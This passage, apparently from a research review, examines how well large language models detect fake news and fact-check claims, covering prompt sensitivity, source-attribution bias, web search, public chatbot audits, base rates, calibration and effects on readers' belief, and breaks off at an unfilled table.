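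Sensitivity to wording also inflates published scores when researchers choose among prompts. In *Are Large Language Models Good Fact Checkers* (2023), ChatGPT wrote ten candidate prompts per task, and the researchers tried each on ten examples before keeping one to three. If ten prompts were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one got nine or more of the ten examples right. Its lead would be due to luck and would disappear on new articles. Researchers who pick a prompt this way need a separate test set for the final score.

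Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. The leading models of late 2026 may be less affected by rewording, but gpt-oss-120b's results suggest that reasoning does not necessarily make a model more consistent.

### The same statement from a different person

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, *Science Advances*, November 2025) changed only the supposed author of a text. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In one condition the prompt named no author. In the others it credited the statement to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed LLM, or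 to one of the four models.

When no author was named, average agreement was mostly above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it for all four models, most of all for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's average fell by 6.2 percentage points across all topics and by 24.4 on international politics, where Grok 2's fell by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

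DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of recognising Taiwan 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that the statement did not fit the One-China principle. Grok 2's score for a statement supporting universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when it was attributed to an American. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models assume people share their government's position and score statements against that position. If so, the scores reflected how typical the statement was of its supposed author rather than the statement itself.

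Each model rated each statement only once per condition, so some of the change in a single statement's rating could be noise. Noise can't explain DeepSeek's 24-point drop, which is an average over about 600 statements.

These were opinions, and the models gave degrees of agreement rather than real-or-fake verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how much a well-known outlet's name would change a verdict on a news report. Testing that would require running a model repeatedly on the same article under each of several outlets' names.

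### When should the source count?

The study's press release, published on the German science news service idw, advises people to ask a model the same question with and without the source, and to treat any change in the answer as a likely bias. This is good advice for judging an argument but too strict for news.

An outlet's record is evidence about whether its next story is true. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs and the Fact-Checking Methodology of Human Experts* makes this argument for new claims, which may have little other evidence for or against them. According to Scientific American, careful readers also consider an outlet's history, along with whether the events are plausible.

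Bayes' rule shows how much the record should matter. In terms of odds, the chance that a story is true divided by the chance that it is false,

odds after reading = odds from the outlet's record × *P*(text | true) / *P*(text | false).

Suppose the wording of a celebrity exclusive is twice as common in false stories as in true ones, so the last fraction is ½. If 95% of the outlet's exclusives turn out to be true, the odds that this one is true are 19 × ½ = 9.5, or a 90% chance. If only 60% do, the odds are 1.5 × ½ = 0.75, or a 43% chance. The detector should label the same text "real" in the first case and "fake" in the second.

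The same shift would be an error if the task were to judge the text alone, for example how well an article supports its claims. It would also be an error if the named source had no bearing on accuracy, or if the detector already had a document that settled the matter. If it has the divorce filing, for example, it hardly matters which site first reported the divorce. An outlet's record counts only if the story really comes from that outlet, since anyone can type "Reuters" above an invented report.

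Testers therefore have to decide what a detector should judge before they count changed verdicts as mistakes. If it should judge whether the story is true, some shift in response to the named outlet is correct, but testers still need to check whether the size of the shift matches the outlet's record of accuracy.

### How well models know the outlets

Using a source's record helps only if the model has that record roughly right. In the 2025 revision of *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, Yang and Menczer (2023) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rate 7,523 news sites from their web addresses alone. They compared the ratings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The models agreed closely with one another, at 0.79 on average, but only moderately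 with human experts, at 0.50. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that their ratings are right.

Only 41% of the sites received ratings from all nine models. The larger models more often marked a site as unknown, which the prompt allowed, while the smaller ones more often made mistakes. Five of the nine misidentified aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, as that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

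In Wenzel Neves and colleagues' study, the models' credibility ratings correlated much more strongly with expert ratings, at between 0.80 and 0.93. But the study covered only 47 outlets, averaged many replies for each, and used a single rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check. Two of the models occasionally named that service in their explanations, so they may have been reproducing its ratings from their training data.

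*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru et al.) compared six models' verdicts on the homepages of 2,286 English-language outlets with NewsGuard's ratings. The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets. Their error rates varied far more on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about a third of the reliable outlets unreliable.

Providing a site's homepage improved the models' ratings surprisingly little. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.78 with only the web address and 0.86 with the page, while GPT-4o mini had 0.77 and 0.79. The models may be basing much of their assessment on what they learned about a site's reputation in training.

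Loru and colleagues also compared the criteria that a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash chose for rating sites with those of 50 non-expert Italian adults. Both ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini then favoured openness about ownership, which is also one of NewsGuard's criteria, while the participants cared more about tone and professional writing. The participants' verdicts agreed with NewsGuard's at close to the rate expected by chance. The system chose its criteria before it had read anything on the site, so although they look more professional than the participants', they may have had little to do with its verdict.

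### Do the ratings lean politically?

Yang and Menczer found that all nine models favoured liberal outlets by default, and that telling a model it was a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings towards that side. Loru and colleagues found that their models tended to mistake reliable right-leaning outlets for unreliable ones. They attribute this to associations between extremist rhetoric and misinformation in the training data, not to a political preference.

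Differences in the outlets' credibility scores could explain part of this tendency. The models often disagreed with the experts about outlets of middling credibility. If more of the reliable right-leaning outlets score close to NewsGuard's dividing line, the models would make more errors on them even without a political lean. Comparing outlets with similar NewsGuard scores would test this explanation.

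Wenzel Neves and colleagues also compared the models with the public. For American outlets, the models' credibility ratings had correlations of 0.36 to 0.44 with Democrats' ratings and −0.24 to −0.01 with Republicans'. This gap doesn't by itself show that the models lean left, because the experts' ratings had a wider one, with correlations of 0.72 with Democrats' and −0.47 with Republicans'. A model that copied the experts perfectly would look more partisan by this measure than any of the three did. Loru and colleagues' comparison is a better test of bias because it counts departures from the experts' ratings, although it assumes that the experts have no lean of their own.

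## Letting the model search for evidence

Lai's models were given only the text of each article, so they couldn't look up a court filing or a statement from an actor's publicist. The most widely used chatbots can now search the web before they answer. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Search should help most with stories the model didn't learn about in training. In experiments, it has helped a great deal when someone had already published a fact-check of the same claim, and much less otherwise.

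### From an article to a verdict

In a search-assisted check, the model picks out an article's claims, writes queries, fetches pages, weighs them as evidence, and gives a verdict or declines to. A mistake at any step affects the steps after it.

Many news articles contain a lot of claims to check. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) extracted claims by hand from 92 news stories written by two LLMs, and typically found 10 to 20 in each. Every claim has to make sense on its own, so "she won the final" must be rewritten to include the player's name, the tournament and the date. In one of their examples, Aryna Sabalenka wins the 2024 Australian Open on 20 January, a week before the actual final. A checker that looked up only the winner would miss the wrong date.

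Queries can be too specific. When Yao and colleagues used whole claims as Google queries, 114 of 697 returned no results. Queries can also be worded as if the rumour were true, and the results may then be mostly pages that repeat it.

Some propagandists publish enough to crowd out other pages. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* reports that the pro-Russian Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, spreading 207 false claims. That is about 17,000 articles per claim, while reliable outlets may have published one or two about it, or none. Euronews (2025) reported that chatbots repeated an invented story about Moldova, and several linked to Pravda sites as evidence.

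Trusting only reputable outlets would avoid that mistake, but reputable outlets sometimes publish false stories. In June 2025 a false story spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The *Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au, which NewsGuard rates 75 and 100 out of 100 for reliability, both carried it, and chatbots then repeated it.

The number of reports can also mislead if they all have the same origin. Suppose a story is as likely to be true as false, and each site is four times more likely to report it if it is true than if it is false. Three independent reports raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a 98% chance that the story is true. If two of the sites copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1, an 80% chance.

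A model should decline to give a verdict when it has too little evidence, but it may guess instead. In an experiment by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a verdict on 74 of the 114 claims for which the search had found nothing. They suspect that the prompt encouraged these verdicts, because it introduced "related search snippets" and then listed none, which could suggest that the claim was false.

Breaking news, local events and stories about people's private lives are the hardest to check by searching. In the first hours after an event, rumours can be online before any reporter has checked them. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) describes how social media users asked chatbots to verify reports during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan, and got more falsehoods. A local event, such as a free rave in a park in Watertown, Massachusetts (one of Yao and colleagues' examples),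 may get a single report or none. A celebrity romance may have dozens of reports that all go back to one unnamed friend, so a search finds many pages but little independent evidence.

### FactAgent and other early systems

Researchers built workflows of this kind before chatbots could search by themselves. FactAgent, from 2024, has an LLM divide the checking of a story into smaller tasks instead of giving an immediate verdict. Its developers tested it on GossipCop and PolitiFact. A related method, hierarchical step-by-step (HiSS) prompting, guides the model to break a claim into smaller ones and check them against outside evidence.

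In *A Comparative Study of Offline Models and Online LLMs*, Xu and Li (2024) objected that FactAgent relied on fixed datasets, which limits how far its results apply to fast-moving news. Web access makes this limitation worse, because a search can return later coverage of an old rumour.

### When a fact-check already exists

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six grades or answer "not enough information". In some tests, they also received summaries of PolitiFact articles, which a program picked from a database of more than 24,000 for their similarity to the claim.

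The table shows macro-F1 for the models tested both with and without web search. The last two columns are for prompts with six summaries. Always answering "false", the most common grade, would score about 0.08.

| Model | Claim only | Web search | Summaries | Summaries and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
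| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Search helped the OpenAI models a lot and made Gemini slightly worse. Only 14 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's replies with search contained a link, and DeVerna and colleagues suggest that it had trouble finding useful pages. The Gemini comparison is cleaner because search was an option on the same model, whereas OpenAI's search versions were separate, newer models. That difference is unlikely to explain a gain of 50 points, though.

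At least part of GPT-4o's gain came from finding existing fact-checks of the claims. In 46% of its replies with search, it linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. GPT-4o mini linked to the right article in 44% of replies but scored much lower, so finding a fact-check doesn't guarantee that a model will use it correctly.

The summaries revealed even more, because each ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six for 98% of the claims, so a model could get a nearly perfect score by recognising it and copying the verdict. GPT-4o got only 86% of the claims right. Its precision was 0.97, which suggests it usually lost points by answering "not enough information" rather than by choosing the wrong verdict.

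DeVerna and colleagues conclude that LLMs are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment supports the claim about access better than the claim about reasoning, since copying a fact-checker's verdict takes little reasoning. Matching claims to old fact-checks is still useful because false claims often come back, but it can't help with a rumour that no fact-checker has examined.

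The models were also poor at recognising when they lacked the evidence. DeVerna and colleagues counted "not enough information" as correct only when the right summary was missing, but the models often gave that answer when they had the summary and gave a grade when they didn't. Without summaries, built-in reasoning raised scores by only 0.06 on average where it helped at all. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

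Scores are higher when the model has to choose only between true and false. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 classified nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims correctly with those two options.

Hiding the original fact-checks makes the test harder. Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, removed PolitiFact's pages from the Google results they gave to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to DeVerna and colleagues, search still improved the true-or-false verdicts, but results on the six-grade scale were inconsistent, ranging from 0% to 86%. Removing one site's pages leaves those of other fact-checkers, who may have examined the same claims.

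### When the search stops before the claim

Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, went further by limiting Google to results from before each claim, when nobody could yet have debunked it. They tested small and mid-sized open models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families on 1,050 claims from 2013 to 2024. A model could run one search, on Google or Wikipedia, and got the top three results as snippets, full pages or summaries.

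According to the paper's abstract, outside information did not significantly improve performance, but the results section reports an improvement, which was largest with summaries. Both statements could be true if the gain was small. The design made a small gain likely because the models could answer without searching, and those answers were based on no more evidence than the ones in the comparison group.

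A fine-tuned RoBERTa that saw only the claims did better than all the LLMs, even those with search results. Since it had no evidence, it had probably learned what kinds of claims fact-checkers tend to rate as false. About 90% of the claims in the collection Fontana and colleagues started from were false, so it had many examples to learn from. RoBERTa's lead therefore isn't a reason to prefer it for checking a new story.

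### When nobody has reported the story

Yao and colleagues' AI-written stories are an even harder test, because many describe events that never happened, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. No outlet had covered these events, and no fact-checker had debunked them. The table shows GPT-4o's verdicts, with and without Google results, on the 697 claims from the stories it had written itself. "Right" includes a few correct verdicts with a wrong explanation.

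| GPT-4o's verdict | True claims, no search | True claims, search | False claims, no search | False claims, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 143 (87%) | 112 (68%) | 206 (39%) | 381 (72%) |
| Wrong | 4 (2%) | 24 (15%) | 29 (5%) | 68 (13%) |
| No verdict | 18 (11%) | 29 (18%) | 297 (56%) | 83 (16%) |

Search raised the number of verdicts GPT-4o gave from 382 to 585, and the number that were right from 349 to 493. But the share of verdicts that were right fell from 91% to 84%.

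The gain came entirely from false claims. On true claims, the model did worse with search, calling 15% of them false instead of 2%. Yao and colleagues attribute 55 of its 92 wrong verdicts with search to irrelevant results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to a lack of results.

An error rate of 15% per claim can produce far more false alarms about whole articles. Suppose a detector calls an article fake if it rejects any of the article's claims, and a completely true article has ten. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong rejection is

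1 − (1 − 24/165)¹⁰ = 0.79.

Without search, the same calculation with 4 errors in 165 gives 0.22. Errors probably cluster within articles, which would lower both figures. The true claims also came from stories that were false overall, and true claims in genuine articles may be easier to confirm. Even so, a detector that checks articles claim by claim needs a less strict rule than "one false claim makes the article fake".

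In Yao and colleagues' test without search, GPT-4o failed on 79.6% of the claims from local stories and 38.9% of those from national or international ones. They counted missing verdicts and wrong explanations as failures, as well as wrong verdicts. GPT-4o gave no verdict in 315 of the 353 failures, so on local news it evidently failed to answer more often than it answered wrongly. The study doesn't report separate results for local and national claims with search, so it is unclear whether search narrows the gap.

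None of these studies reports separate results for entertainment news, but the true claims that models rejected are a reason for caution. Lai found that models often gave the difficulty of verifying a celebrity story as a reason to call it fake. A search that returns nothing relevant could strengthen that tendency, while one that finds evidence such as a court filing could correct the error. Researchers could test which effect is larger by giving DeepSeek search results for the 249 genuine entertainment articles it flagged as fake and for a sample of the genuine ones it didn't flag.

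### Two tests of public chatbots

Experiments with research prompts may not show what ordinary users get. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. They used 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots pointed out the false premise.

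NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse the premise or the sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. An answer that met only some of these conditions was "muddled". For example, Meta AI attributed a false report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, but noted in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

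NPR also put the questions to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. It counted only complete failures, where a chatbot didn't challenge the falsehood at all or every relevant link on a search engine's first page repeated it uncritically. The chatbots failed less often. Their lead is more impressive because the standard is fairly lenient for search engines, which pass with one good link among several bad ones. However, including Yandex in a test with Russian propaganda may have made search look worse than it is for most Americans.

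The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. A model with access to search results can be less helpful than the results themselves.

The models looked much worse in Full Fact's trial. In five months, the charity recorded 39 major errors by Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models, with some entries covering several models. Thirty-three entries are from before it published a fact-check and six are from afterwards. Pictures or video were involved in 27 of the earlier entries. Most of the models said that a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window was real. In a few cases, a model called real material fake. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated.

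The companies objected to the method. Full Fact used the models through APIs, which OpenAI said is not how people typically use ChatGPT. OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. A model that can't open the link may have to guess what the picture shows. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But by then the search could find Full Fact's own articles, which made the task easier.

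### How questions and scoring change the result

The NPR and Full Fact results don't contradict each other. NPR reports a success rate, while Full Fact counts errors without giving the number of questions, so its 39 errors could be a large or small share of the answers. The questions also differed in timing: NewsGuard had already fact-checked each narrative in NPR's test, while Full Fact first asked its questions just before it published its own fact-checks. After publication, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly.

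A published rebuttal doesn't always help, though. Two Gemini models continued to call an AI-generated picture of Earth real after Full Fact had debunked it. For *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), Full Fact ran stills from videos it had already fact-checked through Google Lens, and Google's AI summaries still got at least ten of the clips wrong.

Full Fact got a more favourable result when it changed the questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, every day for ten weeks. None of the models repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive questions. Their typical mistakes were giving outdated facts and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

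Language may also matter. When NPR asked in English how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. NewsGuard asked DeepSeek about the same petition in Mandarin, and DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik to support the false figure. Because the chatbots were also different, we can't tell from these two answers how much language mattered.

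The same answers can produce different failure rates depending on what counts as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

A NewsGuard audit in August 2025 found that chatbots gave false answers about twice as often as a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the increase partly to chatbots answering more questions instead of refusing. The first two rows below come from beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The other rows are calculated from those two, assuming that every remaining answer debunked the false claim.

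| Measure | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 18% | 35% |
| Refusals | 31% | 0% |
| Debunks | 51% | 65% |
| False answers as a share of questions answered | 26% | 35% |
| False answers and refusals together | 49% | 35% |

The chatbots became more likely to spread a falsehood and also more likely to debunk one. If a refusal counts as a failure, they improved. NewsGuard has also counted refusals this way, and the 40% failure rate in its June 2025 audit combined 28% false answers with 12% non-responses. Its audits also include prompts written as if by propagandists who want help spreading a claim. A chatbot that complies has failed a safety test, but that is weak evidence of how it would answer someone who sincerely asks whether the claim is true.

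All 15 narratives in NPR's test were false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly. The test therefore can't show how often chatbots reject true stories, the error at issue in Lai's study. Adding 15 true stories that sound equally surprising would have allowed the test to measure that error.

The testers also have their own interests. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites, and NewsGuard (2025) advertises its chatbot tests as "the leading red-teaming analysis for information reliability", so it stands to gain if AI companies worry about false answers. In the NPR test, it supplied the narratives and fact-checks, helped write the questions and put them to the chatbots, but NPR scored the answers, and the result favoured the chatbots. Full Fact is a charity, but chatbots might replace its kind of work, and it is developing its own benchmark for them. If testers published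 every question and answer, including the correct ones, outsiders could check whether these interests affected the results.

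## What an error rate means once the detector is in use

A platform that plans to put warnings on news stories needs to know how many of those warnings will be wrong. That number depends on both the detector's error rates and how many of the stories are fake.

### The same detector with fewer fakes

In Lai's tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 51.3% of the fake entertainment articles and flagged 17.5% of the genuine ones. The table applies these rates to sets of 10,000 articles with different shares of fakes.

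| Share of fakes | Fakes caught | Real articles flagged | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,565 | 875 | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 24% (as in GossipCop) | 1,231 | 1,330 | 48% | 75% | 76% |
| 10% | 513 | 1,575 | 25% | 79% | 90% |
| 1% | 51 | 1,733 | 3% | 82% | 99% |

The precision column comes from the formula

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*),

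where π is the prevalence, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. With 1% fakes, this is 0.00513 / (0.00513 + 0.17325) = 0.029.

DeepSeek correctly classifies 82.5% of real articles but only 51.3% of fake ones, so its accuracy rises as the share of real articles grows, even though its precision falls sharply.

A "fake" verdict multiplies the odds that a story is fake by *R*/*F*, which is about 2.9 here. If the odds were 1 to 99 before the verdict, they rise only to about 3 to 99. A "real" verdict is not very informative either. With GossipCop's mix of real and fake articles, 16% of the articles that DeepSeek labelled real would be fake.

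Whether 3% precision is good enough depends on how the flags are used. Fact-checkers who read only flagged articles would find about one fake in every 35, compared with one in every 100 if they picked articles at random. If the flags were shown to the public as labels, about 34 of every 35 would be wrong.

The two rates come from one study's entertainment articles and from separate runs of a model whose verdicts often change, so the table is an illustration rather than a forecast. A real stream of articles would also mix different kinds of news. DeepSeek flagged 7.4% of genuine hard news articles. If all the genuine articles were hard news and 1% of the stream were fake, its precision would be only 6.5%, assuming the same recall. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 1.5% of genuine entertainment articles, but with 1% fakes its precision would be about 40% even if it caught every fake.

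### How much of what people read is fake?

The 1% row is close to a well-known estimate. *Evaluating the fake news problem*, by Allen and colleagues (2020), put fake news at 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet and news of any kind at no more than 14.2%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1% of news consumption, as also reported in a presentation by Watts (2021).

Studies of people's web browsing don't suggest a large increase since then. *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* followed 1,069 American adults and found that the share visiting untrustworthy sites continued to decline. In Germany, *Little change in a changing landscape* (2026) compared samples from 2017 and 2024 and found little difference between them. Both studies count visits to untrustworthy publishers rather than false stories.

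Exposure to misinformation also varies widely between readers. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), which used data on all active American adults on the two platforms, found that the average user saw relatively little from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, while a small group saw much more. A detector's warnings would be right more often for that group.

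Some platforms and topics have far more false content. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), professional fact-checkers examined posts from France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. They sampled posts in proportion to views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be included as one with 10,000. Excluding abusive and borderline posts, false or misleading posts made up 25% of the sample on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 11% on X and 1% on LinkedIn. With DeepSeek's two error rates, precision would be about 49% on TikTok and 3% on LinkedIn.

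These percentages describe only what the researchers found by searching for five topics prone to misinformation, such as health and the war in Ukraine. Half of their search terms were ambiguous or typical of false claims. They also filtered out celebrity gossip, so the results don't show how common fake entertainment news is.

The share of fakes is probably higher among stories that people choose to check. If half of the stories people paste into a chatbot are false, the first row of the table applies, and three-quarters of the "fake" verdicts are right. But the share is hard to measure, partly because experts disagree about which posts are false. *Fact-check?* (2026) gives later figures from the study of requests to Grok, in which professional fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time.

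### Skill and readiness to say "fake"

To separate a detector's skill from its readiness to say "fake", a researcher can ignore the model's label and use its credibility score. The program then calls an article fake if the score is below some threshold, which the researcher can move. Here are invented results for one detector at four thresholds:

| Call it fake if the score is below | Fakes caught | Real articles flagged | Precision with 24% fakes |
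|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 3% | 68% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 12% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 30% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 60% | 32% |

Every row uses the same model and the same scores, and only the threshold for labelling an article fake changes. Each row is a point on the ROC curve, which plots the share of fakes caught on the vertical axis against the share of real articles flagged on the horizontal axis. The curve runs from 0% on both axes, where the detector flags nothing, to 100% on both, where it flags everything. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal, and the curve bends further towards the top left corner as the detector gets better. The area under the curve, called the ROC-AUC, is about 0.76 here.

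DeepSeek flagged 17.5% of real articles and caught 51.3% of fakes, which happens to put it very close to this invented curve. A model that flagged 1.5% of real articles, as Claude did, and caught 10% of fakes would also fall very close to it. Claude's recall was not reported, but if it were that low, Claude would be no better than DeepSeek at telling real articles from fake ones and would only have a higher threshold for flagging them.

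Researchers can draw the curve for a real model only if a low score means that the article is doubtful. This may not always be true of DeepSeek's scores, so researchers should compare them with the labels before choosing a threshold.

Training may also change how readily a model labels claims false. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) examines how an open recipe for post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, changes whose claims LLM fact-checkers accept. The prompts show a claim with an invented account profile and vary only the person's job, for example from accountant to line cook. In one of the preliminary studies, the job seemed to affect a 7-billion-parameter model's verdicts, but the effect came from a rescaling of the model's scores. A difference in average scores between two groups, such as gossip and hard news, could be misleading for the same reason.

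### Why each genre needs its own recall

Interpreting the gap between DeepSeek's false-positive rates for gossip and hard news requires knowing how many fake hard-news articles the model catches, which Lai did not measure.

Suppose it catches 32% of them. Both genres would then lie on the same invented curve, so the model would separate real from fake equally well in both but would be more likely to label gossip fake. A stricter threshold for gossip could close the gap, but it would lower recall on fake gossip from 51% to about 32%.

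Now suppose the model catches 70% of fake hard news. It is then better at hard news both in catching fakes and in avoiding false positives. Changing the threshold for gossip could still equalise the false-positive rates, but the model would then catch fake gossip at less than half the rate it catches fake hard news. To catch more fake gossip without wrongly flagging more true stories, it would need better evidence about celebrity stories.

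Even if error rates were equal, warnings would be less trustworthy on the kind of news with a smaller share of fakes. Suppose 24% of gossip and 5% of hard news were fake. If a detector had DeepSeek's rates for gossip and a recall of 32% on hard news, 48% of its warnings on gossip would be correct, compared with about 18% on hard news. Genuine gossip would get false warnings more than twice as often as genuine hard news, but a warning on gossip would still be more likely to be correct. Publishers care about how often genuine stories are flagged, while readers care about how likely a warning is to be correct. A single threshold generally can't satisfy both groups when the shares of fakes differ.

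### Can the model tell when it is unsure?

A detector could avoid many errors by giving verdicts only when it is confident, provided that it is right more often when it is more confident. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models with the Brier score, the average of

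(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A model that says 90% adds 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, while one that always says 50% scores 0.25. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random with suitably low confidence, even though their accuracy was reasonable.

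Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Neither study was about news, but if a similar pattern held there, the model would be too sure about obscure stories, where readers most need a warning that it doesn't know.

Researchers can correct a model's confidence afterwards by comparing it with how often the model was right. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) does this for each claim in an answer, using signals such as whether the model repeats the claim when asked again. Low-confidence claims can then go to a search or a human reviewer. The method reduced calibration errors on factual questions but had trouble with questions built on a false premise. Of the questions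 tested, these are the most like fake news, because a hoax also presents something untrue as fact.

A correction made on one dataset may fail on another with a different share of fakes. Suppose that half of the GossipCop articles with a score of 0.5 are fake. In a stream with 1% fakes, the odds for an article with that score would be

1 × (1/99) / (24/76) = 0.032,

or about a 3% chance of being fake. This assumes that real and fake articles each get the same range of scores as before. A platform therefore has to recalibrate on a sample of its own stories.

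### What abstaining does to the score

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) treats abstention as a trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes on the ones answered. Readers can judge that trade-off only if researchers report both the share of questions answered and the accuracy of the answers.

In an experiment run before most chatbots could search the web, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 check 40 political headlines, half of them true (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2024).

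| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| False | 4 | 18 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |

ChatGPT was right in 21 of its 25 definite verdicts, or 84%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, counted "unsure" as wrong and reported an accuracy of 52%. Neither figure shows that ChatGPT was unsure about 13 true headlines but only two false ones, or that 22 of its definite verdicts were "false". A model like this would rarely confirm a true story, so its effect on readers would depend on how they interpret "unsure".

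### What verdicts do to readers

DeVerna and colleagues recruited 2,159 Americans and asked half of them whether they believed each headline and the other half whether they would share it. Within each half, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's checks, some could click to see those checks, and some saw fact-checks written by people. The main measure was discernment, which for belief is the proportion of true headlines a person believes minus the proportion of false headlines they believe.

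Seeing ChatGPT's fact-checks narrowed the gap between readers' belief in true and false headlines by 4.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Human fact-checks widened the gap by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. The human checks presumably gave the right verdict far more often, and readers weren't told who had written them, so the result doesn't prove that people trust humans more.

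When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.75 points (95% confidence interval 6.89 to 18.67). When it was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.12 points. Many people rated these headlines, but ChatGPT called only four true headlines false and was unsure about only two false ones, so the size of the effect on other stories is uncertain.

People who chose to click on the checks were more likely to believe false headlines, even those that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false. This is weaker evidence of harm, because people decided which headlines to check and may have clicked on stories they already found plausible.

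Newer chatbots give more accurate verdicts, but people seem to follow the wrong ones as well as the right ones. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo had 705 Americans each question a chatbot about eight political headlines. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1 with web search, and the researchers gave it a left-leaning or right-leaning character and limited its sources to match. It correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones, depending on its leaning and the study. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. The table shows the average change in trust in two studies.

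| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
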